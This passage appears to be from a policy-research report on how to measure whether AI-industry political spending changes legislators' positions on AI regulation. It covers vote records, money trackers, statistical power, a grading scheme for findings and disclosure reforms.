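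The tally also doesn't show the disagreement among senators. Senator Ted Cruz voted to remove the moratorium he had proposed, The Washington Times (2025) reports. He and Senator Marsha Blackburn had discussed shortening it to five years and adding exceptions, but couldn't agree on the wording. A dataset that used this vote to code Cruz as an opponent of preemption would be wrong.

The House never voted on the moratorium separately. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove it, but the Rules Committee blocked the attempt, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The whole bill passed the House by one vote with the moratorium, as MeriTalk reports, and by four votes without it, according to Inside Privacy. The Senate had changed other parts of the bill too, so comparing the two votes can't isolate the moratorium's effect.

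The committee vote is a little more informative. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, offered an amendment to delete the moratorium, which he called a giveaway to Big Tech, according to Privacy Daily (2025). The amendment lost 24 to 29. But two other amendments to the same part of the bill and a motion to recess lost by the same count, so members were almost certainly voting with their parties. The committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) links to a record of each vote.

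The ten bills that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 mostly fund research and training or create voluntary standards. Members cast only two no votes out of 324 on whether to approve them. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that neither dissenter commented on his vote at the meeting.

The September bill was similarly uncontroversial. It would require state utility regulators to consider making data centers pay some of the costs of new power generation (Santaliz, 2026, *House votes to curb AI data center costs*).

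### The vote that divided both parties

House Republicans voted 162 to 32 for the KIDS Act, a package of online child safety measures, and Democrats voted 104 to 85 for it, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 29, 2026* (2026). The party figures add up to one fewer yes vote than the official total, probably because a member of neither party also voted yes.

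This is enough variation for a study. If half of the voting members in each party had received money, a simple comparison could reliably detect an effect of about 15 percentage points among Republicans or 20 among Democrats. The data are also easy to get. The Congressional Record shows how each member voted and that 47 didn't vote, and Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 588* (2026) provides the votes for download, along with a chart of members' ideology scores.

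It is hard to work out what a vote meant. Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, counts 14 measures in the package, most of them about social media, games, pornography and data. One sets rules for chatbots that talk to minors. A member could easily have voted on the package without caring about the chatbot rules.

Members also opposed the bill for different reasons. Politico's *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026) reports that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was influenced by a warning from 45 state attorneys general that the bill could limit states' power to protect children. Representative Thomas Massie called the bill a danger to privacy. NetChoice, a technology trade group, also opposed it, partly on free speech grounds. A researcher who coded every no vote as support for the industry would count Ocasio-Cortez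 as the industry's ally.

In *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act*, Zweifel-Keegan writes that the committee expected White House backing for its compromise, possibly in exchange for later support for AI preemption. If there was such a deal, a yes vote on the KIDS Act could reflect a member's position on AI preemption.

The March committee vote doesn't provide a comparable earlier position either, because the bill changed before June. The version the committee approved in March (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Full Committee Markup Recap*) would have overridden state laws on children's online safety, while the June version let states keep stricter rules. The Washington Times (2026) reports that preemption of state laws was one of the Democrats' objections to the March version. A Democrat who opposed the bill in March and supported it in June may have just preferred the new text.

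### Where federal preemption stands

Republicans tried to revive preemption in November 2025 (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September combined preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

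None of these proposals had received a floor vote by mid-September. St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act, a separate proposal to create federal oversight of the most advanced AI, was introduced on July 23 and was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

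*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, December 7, 2026) still described American AI law as a patchwork and a federal standard as a possibility. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then will expire. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but the new leaders will decide which versions get a vote. A second preemption vote may therefore be on a very different proposal from the first.

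Blackburn led the effort to remove the moratorium in 2025, but by June 2026 she was working with the White House on a children's safety package that could override some state AI laws, according to Politico. She may have wanted the same thing all along despite the apparent reversal, because her complaint in 2025 was that the moratorium's wording wouldn't let states protect their citizens. To code her position, a researcher needs to read the text of both the moratorium and the package.

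### What lies below the floor vote

Members also leave other records of their positions on AI:

| Record | When it becomes public | Usual form | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee votes | Within 48 hours in the House | A PDF listing members' votes | Committees decide many questions by voice vote |
| Cosponsorship | Usually within days | Names and dates on Congress.gov | Not signing reveals little |
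| Amendments filed but not offered | Often before the vote | Numbered text | Lists can be incomplete |
| Letters | When the signers release them | PDFs on many different websites | No central archive |
| Hearing questions | Video the same day, official transcripts often months later | Video and text | Only members of that committee take part |
| Campaign websites | Immediately | Web pages | Campaigns can edit or delete them |
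| Questionnaire answers | If the sponsor publishes them | No standard form | Some candidates don't reply |

The June meeting of the House Science Committee shows how few amendments can reach a recorded vote. Of the 28 amendments listed on the Republican majority's page, the committee adopted 19 by voice vote, members withdrew 7, and 2 got a recorded vote.

The House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists two more, both from Rivas. According to Roll Call, she told the committee that the majority had threatened to pull a data center bill if she offered an amendment about the effects on nearby communities. A researcher who used only the majority's page would have missed it.

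A withdrawn amendment can show a position. Obernolte proposed raising the annual budget for the federal AI standards center from $20 million to $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because he wasn't sure how much the center needed. Nobody voted on the amendment, but it is clear evidence that he wanted a larger center.

Amendments also provide dates. Blackburn submitted hers on June 30, 2025, the day before the Senate adopted it, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). Public notice of committee votes can be short too. The House Energy and Commerce Committee published *Chairman Guthrie Announces Full Committee Markup of 29 Bills* (2026) on July 16 for a meeting on July 20. Lobbyists often know about a vote earlier, so an event study shouldn't assume that donors first heard about it from the announcement.

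Some members explain their votes more fully than others on their websites. Rep. Cloud's *KIDS Act* page gives his vote and a summary of the bill. *Rep. Roy Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), from Rep. Chip Roy's office, also gives his reasons, including his view that a law should empower parents. A statement like this makes a vote much easier to code, although members may choose reasons that sound good to voters.

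Hearings are useful because some took place before the AI super PACs existed. At a House hearing on May 21, 2025, Representative Gus Bilirakis discussed the moratorium and the need to protect American leadership in AI, according to MeriTalk. The super PAC Leading the Future launched three months later. Researchers could compare what members said at that hearing with what they said about preemption in 2026.

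### State records in California and New York

Most votes on AI bills take place in state legislatures. California and New York have both passed laws on advanced AI. Both states publish a lot of data, but with different gaps.

California's legislative website keeps every version of a bill and can highlight the changes between them. It also shows how each member voted in committee and on the floor. A bill needs a majority of all members, including those who are absent, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Researchers should therefore record missing votes instead of dropping them.

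The biggest gap in the public record is the suspense file, where the appropriations committees hold bills that would cost the state money. The committees announce which bills can proceed, and many of the others die without a recorded vote or a public explanation. If a donor persuaded a committee chair to hold an AI bill, the voting data might contain no trace of it.

Companies that lobby California's government file quarterly reports listing the bills they worked on, but not which side they took or which legislators they met. Committee staff list groups that support or oppose each bill, which helps to show the companies' positions. Contribution records generally include individual donors' employers. California also requires legislators to report large payments that donors make to charities at the legislators' request. A study of campaign donations alone would miss these payments.

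New York publishes the versions of each bill and members' floor votes, but important changes can come after those votes. The legislature passed its AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that the legislature would have to pass separately. The June vote shows who supported the original bill but not who wanted to weaken it.

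Lobbyists in New York file reports every two months that identify bills and the officials or offices lobbied, sometimes only in general terms. The state's contribution records have traditionally left out most donors' employers, which makes AI donors harder to find. Matching donors' names with federal filings can help, but it misses people who give only to state candidates.

### More votes, but different bills

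The 50 states have more than 7,000 legislators, so a study that combines many states could detect effects too small to find in Congress. But legislators in the same state vote on the same bill under the same leaders and governor, so 200 votes from one state provide less information than 200 unrelated votes.

The bills also differ, so a legislator could oppose one and support another without changing her mind. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In 2025, he signed a milder one that requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

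Combining different bills carelessly can create an effect from nothing. Suppose two states each have 100 legislators, and donations don't change any votes:

| | Recipients who support regulation | Non-recipients who support regulation |
|---|---|---|
| State A, mild bill | 16 of 20 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| State B, strict bill | 24 of 60 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Both states | 40 of 80 (50%) | 80 of 120 (67%) |

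Recipients appear 17 percentage points less likely to support regulation because most of them voted on the strict bill. The solution is to compare legislators only with others who voted on the same bill:

vote(i, j) = legislator(i) + bill(j) + b × money(i, j) + error(i, j)

Here money(i, j) is what legislator i received before the vote on bill j, and bill(j) accounts for how popular that bill was overall. But bills that donors don't care about still dilute the estimate, as they do in a broad voting score. The best bills to combine are those with nearly identical provisions, which text matching can help researchers find.

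State legislators also respond to pressure from outside the state. Utah Republican Doug Fiefia's bill on advanced AI died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If AI donors had given to Utah senators at the same time, a researcher could easily have mistaken the letter's effect for the effect of their donations.

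### Three tests for choosing an outcome

The first test is whether legislators' positions vary within parties. If they don't, the effect of money will be hard to separate from the effect of party. The 99 to 1 vote fails this test because almost everyone voted the same way, and the committee vote on the moratorium probably fails it because members split so closely along party lines.

An outcome also needs to recur so that researchers can compare the same legislator over time. In the congressional votes in the first table, members never had two separate chances to vote on the same stand-alone preemption proposal. Statements meet this requirement better, because members have had to respond to several proposals since 2025.

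Finally, the legislator should have taken a position before the money arrived. For the AI super PACs, that means before August 2025, or before each group's launch if that was later. This cutoff wouldn't work for the large technology companies, whose PACs had been donating for years. A member's first AI donation may also have come much earlier than the first super PAC ad.

In Congress, statements about preemption come closest to passing all three tests, as long as researchers can code them reliably. State votes offer far more cases, but their value depends on finding similar bills.

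| Outcome | Varies within parties? | Recurs? | Position before the money? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate vote to remove the moratorium | No | Not in the same form | Yes, for super PAC money | Poor |
| House votes on the budget package | Very little | Yes, but the AI provision was in only one version | Not on AI specifically | Very poor |
| Committee vote on the moratorium | Probably not | Not in the same form | Yes, for super PAC money | Useful only as a baseline |
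| KIDS Act floor vote | Yes | Only with a different text | Sometimes, on child safety | Fair, but weak on AI |
| Science Committee and data center votes | No | Possibly | Rarely | Poor |
| Amendments, including withdrawn ones | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Good, but covers few members |
| Cosponsorship | Often | When sponsors reintroduce a bill | Sometimes | Fair |
| Statements, letters and hearing questions on preemption | Yes | Often | For members who spoke in early 2025 | Good |
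| Campaign websites and questionnaires | Often | Usually each election | Rarely | Fair |
| State votes on similar AI bills | Depends on the bill | Often | In some states | Good |

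## A monitoring plan for AI policy

The Congress that opens in January 2027 is a good place to start testing whether AI money shifts legislators' positions. Many members will be new, and sponsors will have to reintroduce their AI bills. A group of about three people could do the work, partly because others already collect most of the data on money and share it for free.

### What existing trackers do and claim

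The best-known tracker is Tech Influence Watch, which follows crypto and AI money in federal elections. White runs it alone, adds companies and people by hand, and publishes the code. It doesn't cover state campaign finance or spending not reported to the FEC. According to Citation Needed's *Frequently asked questions*, White decides case by case which executives' gifts seem connected to their industry and hides the names of donors who don't hold senior jobs.

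Transformer, a publication about AI policy, has a more automated tracker. According to *About This Tracker*, it checks for new filings every six hours, matches donors to AI companies by employer, and replaces old filings with amended ones. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* sorts spending by what each group wants. contributions.fyi's *Open data* offers a free download that covers 539 current members of Congress and links each PAC to the organization behind it.

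Some trackers follow only one side. For example, the advocacy group Demand Progress's AI Money Watch covers only Leading the Future (*New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending*, 2026).

| Tracker | How it sorts AI money |
|---|---|
| Tech Influence Watch | Labels both Leading the Future and Public First's super PACs as supporting the AI industry or its candidates |
| Transformer | "Pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" |
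| PaidForPolitics | Lighter regulation, stronger regulation, and company PACs |
| AI Money Watch | Leading the Future only |
| contributions.fyi | By the donor's sector, not by position on AI |

None of these trackers tests whether the money it counts changed anything, but the people who run them often write as if it had. In *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, White said the two industries had spent more than $400 million "to buy Congress." Demand Progress said its site shows which candidates the super PAC "is buying."

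Common Dreams, a progressive news site, went further and described AI Money Watch as a way to see which candidates are "on the take." One of its examples was Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat. Leading the Future had spent more than $982,000 on ads supporting Torres, but none of that money went to him. The article also says Torres had introduced a bill to encourage AI innovation the year before, so Leading the Future may have supported him because he already agreed with it.

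### Recording positions before the new money arrives

The first step is to record what each member has said about AI. In NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, an editor at the news outlet describes doing this alone. She sorted 256 members into "critical," "positive" and "mixed" using their bills and public statements, then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 more sent statements.

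After press staff objected by email, the ratings of about a dozen Democrats, or about 9 percent of the 134 in the database, changed from "critical" to "mixed". Only one Republican office asked for a change. If a researcher had used the first version as the baseline and the second as the outcome, it would have looked as if the industry had persuaded those Democrats, even though their ratings changed only because their staff objected.

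The monitoring group should therefore save a dated copy of its baseline before contacting anyone, and store the replies separately. It also needs narrower questions than whether a member is critical of AI. Three would be enough to begin with:

- Should federal law override state AI laws?
- Should the developers of the most advanced models have binding safety duties?
- Should AI companies be liable for harm their products cause?

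For each question, a coder records "yes," "no," "mixed" or "nothing on record," along with the quotation, its date and a saved copy of the page. "Nothing on record" will be common, since NOTUS found too little material to classify 279 of the 535 members.

January 2027 is also too late for some members. PaidForPolitics lists 51 candidates whom groups favoring lighter regulation spent money for or against in the 2026 cycle, and groups on the other side have a list too. For anyone on these lists who won, the monitoring group should look for a statement from before the first ad or gift. If there isn't one, the member can still be used to study the effect of new money, but not the effect of AI money in general.

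### Fixing the donor list

The group then lists the donors that count and assigns each to a side based on the policies that donor has publicly asked for. Trackers don't all do this, which is why PaidForPolitics and Tech Influence Watch classify the Anthropic-backed super PACs so differently. Testing legislators' positions requires knowing what a donor asked for but not why, so the test doesn't depend on whether White is right that Anthropic's safety efforts often serve to disadvantage its competitors.

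Donor labels should be neutral, such as "lighter rules" and "stricter rules." Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) quotes Transformer's labels, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety," which both sound like compliments. A third category should cover donors whose aims are mixed or unclear, which would include most large companies' PACs.

PaidForPolitics counts $36.0 million in spending and contributions for lighter regulation and $26.8 million for stronger regulation, so a tracker that followed only the money for lighter regulation would miss 43 percent of the total. It would also never flag a member who moved toward stricter rules after getting help from Public First.

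What each total counts matters as much as which side the money supports. Those two figures add up to $62.8 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) says that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* lists more than $207 million going to 851 federal recipients, including $42 million for Donald Trump. All three totals could be right, because the first counts what groups spent on races and the other two count what donors gave.

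Even similar totals can be based on different decisions about which spending to count. Gage's guide to the AI groups put industry-side spending at $27.9 million. PaidForPolitics lists the same amount for spending supporting candidates, plus $8.2 million for spending opposing candidates, so Gage's figure may leave out the ads attacking Alex Bores.

### Registering the tests in advance

Before looking at any new votes or statements, the group should post its plan in a public registry that records the date. The plan should name the outcomes, the donor list, the legislators it will compare, the size of difference it will treat as a finding, and the dates of the tests.

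Without a plan, it is very easy to find something. Three outcomes, four definitions of AI money and two chambers make 24 possible tests. If the money had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be:

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71

The main outcome should be public positions on preemption. Amendments, cosponsorships and recorded votes can be secondary outcomes. The group should also record how active members are, since a donor may only want a legislator to do less. *Campaign contributions and legislative behavior* (Parmigiani, 2025) found that members of Congress whose donations came from a more concentrated set of donors sponsored fewer bills, gave fewer floor speeches and appeared less often as witnesses before committees. This is only a correlation, but a study of positions alone would miss it.

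Testing again after every filing raises the risk of a false alarm, just as testing many outcomes does. Over the eight quarters of a Congress, that risk would rise from 5 percent to more than 15 percent, even for a single outcome. The group can update the money data as often as it likes, but it should test for effects only twice, at the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, with a significance threshold of 2.5 percent each time.

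### How small an effect could the group detect?

Suppose 100 House members receive AI money, 335 don't, and about half of each group would support preemption anyway. For one vote:

standard error = √(0.25 ÷ 100 + 0.25 ÷ 335) = 0.057

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × 0.057 = 0.16, or 16 points

This assumes the conventional 80 percent power. If the money changed the votes of 10 of the 100 recipients, those votes could easily decide a close bill, but the study would probably not detect the effect.

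Repeated votes help because the group can compare each member's later votes with her earlier ones. Suppose that, without the money, 10 percent of members would switch sides between any two votes, half in each direction. The table also includes 20 state chambers of 100 members each, with a quarter of the members funded.

| What the group compares | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| One House vote | 16 points |
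| One House vote before the money and one after | 10 points |
| Two House votes before and two after | 7 points |
| One vote in each of 20 state chambers | 7 points |
| One vote before and one after in each of 20 state chambers | 5 points |

These figures are too optimistic because they assume legislators are independent cases, when members share leaders and vote on the same text. If party leaders pressure members from competitive districts the night before a vote, and those members also received most of the AI money, the gap between funded and unfunded members will change for a reason unrelated to the donors. Adding more members from the same chamber doesn't fix this, because the same event affected them too.

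Suppose events like this typically shift the gap by 10 points on any one vote. For a single House vote, the minimum detectable effect becomes:

2.8 × √(0.057² + 0.10²) = 0.32, or 32 points

With 20 state chambers, separate events partly cancel out:

2.8 × √(0.026² + 0.10² ÷ 20) = 0.10, or 10 points

The main advantage of state legislatures is therefore the number of chambers, not the number of legislators. But the bills have to be similar, and collecting the money data takes a lot of work. Citation Needed says reconciling 50 state systems is beyond White's capacity. A small group could start with California and New York, which have 333 legislators in four chambers. If a quarter of them received money, the minimum detectable effect on one vote in each chamber would be about 23 points.

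### Why not test each member separately?

Readers will want to know about their own representative, but testing each of the 535 members of Congress separately at the 5 percent level would flag about 27 of them (535 × 0.05) by chance, even if the money influenced nobody.

Testing members individually would produce many false accusations even if some members really were influenced. Suppose 20 were, and each test has a 30 percent chance of detecting it, which is generous given how few AI votes there are. The tests would correctly flag 6 members and wrongly flag about 26 of the other 515, so about four out of five accusations would be false.

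A stricter threshold of about 1 in 10,700 (5 percent divided by 535) would prevent most of these errors and keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent. But a member who was otherwise equally likely to vote either way would have to side with the donor 14 times in a row to reach that threshold, and Congress is unlikely to hold 14 useful votes on AI in two years.

The group should therefore test its claims on groups of legislators and treat a pattern in one member's record as a reason to ask questions.

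### Three grades of finding

The group can avoid most overstatement by giving every finding a grade before publishing it.

| Grade | Evidence it needs | What the group may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A pattern worth asking about | A dated position, money after it, and then a move toward what the donor wants | Nothing under the member's name until she has had a chance to reply |
| 2. A pattern that selection alone does not explain well | The old position held until shortly before the gift, similar members without money moved less, and the difference passes the registered threshold | The dates, the comparison and the member's reply, without saying that money caused the change |
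| 3. An estimated effect | Something outside the control of the donor and the legislators decided who got money or when | The average effect and its margin of error, for the group as a whole |

Representative Marsh is an invented member who has opposed preemption since 2026. She repeats her opposition at a hearing in April 2027. On May 12, a PAC that wants lighter rules gives her campaign $10,000, and in September she cosponsors a preemption bill.

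This is a grade 1 pattern. The group first checks for its own mistakes, such as a misread quotation or a gift that went to someone else named Marsh. Then it asks her office about the change. Her staff say she changed her mind because the bill now protects state child safety laws, but the group finds the same protection in the draft she criticized in April. It also checks whether her whole party shifted over the summer and finds that most members kept their positions.

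To reach grade 2, the group needs a comparison. It finds 40 members of Marsh's party, including Marsh, who opposed preemption in the baseline and represent similar districts. The PAC gave to 10 of them, and 6 of those 10 now support preemption, compared with 3 of the other 30. If the money were unrelated to the changes, chance would produce a gap that large in the PAC's favor about 3 times in 1,000. The group had registered a threshold of 1 percent for this comparison, so the result passes.

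The group then looks for other things that could have changed the funded members' positions. They might have joined a committee that oversees AI or heard more from lobbyists, or a company might have announced a data center in their district. Even if the funded and unfunded members are alike in everything the group can measure, the group can't say that the money changed Marsh's position. Her statement in April makes it harder to argue that she had already changed her mind by May, but the PAC may have heard privately that she and a few others were wavering.

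For grade 3, the group needs some luck. Suppose a court case in 2028 reveals that the PAC had approved identical gifts to 200 members and was paying them in alphabetical order. Its bank froze the account after the first 100 names, and the rest got nothing until October. Marsh was number 97. By the end of September, 24 of the first 100 had moved toward preemption, compared with 10 of the second 100:

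effect = 24 − 10 = 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 24

The group should check that the two halves of the alphabet held similar positions at baseline, and that no other donor was using the same list. Members in the second half may also have known that a donation was coming, which would make the estimate too low.

Even this doesn't settle the question about Marsh. About 10 of the 24 members who moved would have done so without the money. If nothing else distinguishes them, and the money pushed nobody the other way, the chance that the money caused any one of them to move is 14 ÷ 24, or 58 percent. Given the margin of error, that chance could be from about 16 percent to 100 percent.

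Many published claims about AI money would not earn a grade. In April 2026, The Texas Tribune (2026) quoted Paul Jorgensen, a co-author of the Dodd-Frank study, saying that super PAC spending "will certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote." He may be right, but this was a forecast, because Congress had not held a separate vote on preemption since the super PACs were founded. Campaign Legal Center says that the industry's early spending on the Trump administration generated clear "returns." To get past grade 1, that claim would need evidence that the administration wouldn't have chosen the same policies anyway.

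### Staff, cost and delay

The baseline is the largest task. If one coder spends an hour on each of the 535 members and a second coder spends an hour on each of a fifth of them, the coding takes 535 + 107 = 642 hours. Three people could finish in a little over five weeks. A language model could find most of the statements much faster, but people would still have to check its work.

After that, one person can probably keep up with the federal money data, judging by White's tracker. A reasonable team would be one full-time person coding positions, one half-time person handling the money data, and a statistician for about a day a week. At an assumed $50 an hour including overhead, 1.75 full-time jobs for two years would cost about $350,000. State data would add to the cost, but the group could save money by building on the free files from contributions.fyi and the open code from Tech Influence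 Watch.

Filing schedules limit how soon donations become public, and more staff wouldn't change that. PaidForPolitics' *Late money* updates every 15 minutes, which is useful for outside spending, but campaigns report most gifts only once a quarter. Super PACs can choose to report their donors only twice a year in years with no federal election, so a donation received in January 2027 may not be disclosed until the end of July.

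After each filing, the group should import the new records, check the largest matches by hand, and publish a dated version of the whole dataset. It should also keep the old versions, because if an amended filing replaces the original, nobody can later work out what legislators could have known when they voted.

### The harm of a false accusation

A legislator who is wrongly accused of selling her vote can't prove her innocence, because nobody can observe what she would have done without the money. Her next opponent can quote the accusation in an ad even after the group withdraws it. Readers who remember the mistake may also dismiss a later accusation that is correct.

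The group should send each legislator her own record before publishing anything about her beyond the public filings, and allow perhaps ten working days for a reply. It should post corrections on the same page as the original claim and in a public log. It should not use words like "bought", whatever the grade of evidence, because even an estimated effect doesn't show that anyone made a deal.

Publishing names can also harm donors. Vandewalker (2026) notes in *A Better Balance for Campaign Finance Disclosure* that some donors to California's 2008 ballot measure against same-sex marriage allegedly received death threats after the state published their details. An engineer who gives $300 has almost no influence on AI policy, so the group should follow White's example and leave out the names of small donors.

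Finally, the group needs to disclose who funds it. An NPR story on AI election spending, carried by WYSU, ends with a disclosure that Anthropic is a financial supporter of NPR. It is better for a monitoring group to refuse money from either side's donors, because taking it would make it hard to convince anyone that the group treats both sides alike.

### Which disclosure changes would help most?

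The DISCLOSE Act is probably the most useful proposal now before Congress. According to *The DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Whitehouse, 2026), the bill would require any organization that spends more than $10,000 on elections to promptly name donors who gave more than $10,000. It would also stop groups from hiding a donor by passing the money through another organization.

This would help on both sides of the AI debate. Axios reports that Public First's nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors, gave nearly $10 million in one quarter to the super PAC that supported Bores. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes this use of "dark money" groups, but also points out gaps on the other side. For example, as a government contractor, the AI company Perplexity can't legally spend on elections, but a technically separate entity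 called Perplex AI gave Leading the Future $100,000.

An exception makes the act slightly less useful for this purpose. An organization can pay for its election spending from a separate fund and name only that fund's donors. A donor who pays for the organization's rent and staff would stay anonymous, even though the gift lets the organization spend more of its other donations on elections.

Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* calls for political advertisers to name their donors before Election Day. A monitoring group would also benefit from knowing about large gifts before important votes, which would require fast reporting all year.

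Vandewalker supports the DISCLOSE Act but also wants the FEC to publish less about ordinary donors. The FEC would stop publishing street addresses and would raise the threshold for naming donors from $200 to at least $800, roughly the equivalent of $200 in 1980. The higher threshold would affect the group very little, but without addresses it would be harder to match records to donors.

Vandewalker proposes giving researchers the full data if they agree not to publish anything that identifies a donor. This is sensible for academic work but would suit a public tracker less well, because the group could match donors by address to improve its totals, but outsiders couldn't check the matches.

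Some disclosure gaps matter less here. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses two of Leading the Future's affiliates of hiding whom they pay. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, each affiliate sent more than 90 percent of its spending to two Delaware corporations registered on the same day. This would be a serious breach of the rules if true, but knowing which company made an ad wouldn't reveal much about whether the ad changed a legislator's position.

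If lobbying reports named the legislators whom lobbyists contacted, researchers could separate the effect of a donation from the effect of the meetings around it. This change might help more than any of those above, though neither Whitehouse's summary nor Vandewalker's brief includes it.

### How donors and legislators could adapt

Once donors know what the group measures, some will avoid it, and they already have many ways to do so. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes Lead Left, a "pop-up" super PAC that spent over $2.4 million on ads in Democratic primaries. Lead Left timed its activity around the reporting deadlines, as current law allows, so that voters couldn't learn who funded it until after those primaries.

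Donors could also move money to state races or nonprofits, or give just under the amount the group treats as important. The group can check for the latter by counting gifts just below and just above that threshold. If the threshold is $10,000, and 40 donors give between $9,000 and $9,999 while only 5 give between $10,000 and $11,000, some of the 40 are probably avoiding the threshold, unless a legal limit explains the gap.

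Legislators can make monitoring harder by saying less. The Democratic offices that asked NOTUS for a "mixed" label may have been describing their real views, but changes in a vague position are also harder to detect. A member who expects a donation could announce her new position first, so that the donor appears to be supporting someone who already agreed. Others might work through amendments that pass by voice vote. The group should keep comparing bill texts with donors' requests, and record when a member who used to speak clearly about preemption stops talking about it.

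Monitoring could help a super PAC intimidate legislators. White told NPR that much of this spending is meant to send a message to other candidates, and that the winning side will use its victories as a threat. A page that shows how much Leading the Future spent against Bores could spread that message to legislators who would otherwise miss it. Also reporting how much the other side spent to defend Bores would make the page more accurate and probably less frightening.

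If the link between money and positions weakens after the tracker launches, the group won't know whether influence has declined or become less visible. The group could learn more by publishing the position pages for a randomly chosen half of Congress in 2027 and the rest in 2028, while keeping the same private records on everyone. Comparing the halves during the first year would show how publication changes what legislators say. With 535 members, the minimum detectable effect on a yes-or-no position is about 12 percentage points, so the experiment would detect only a fairly large reaction.
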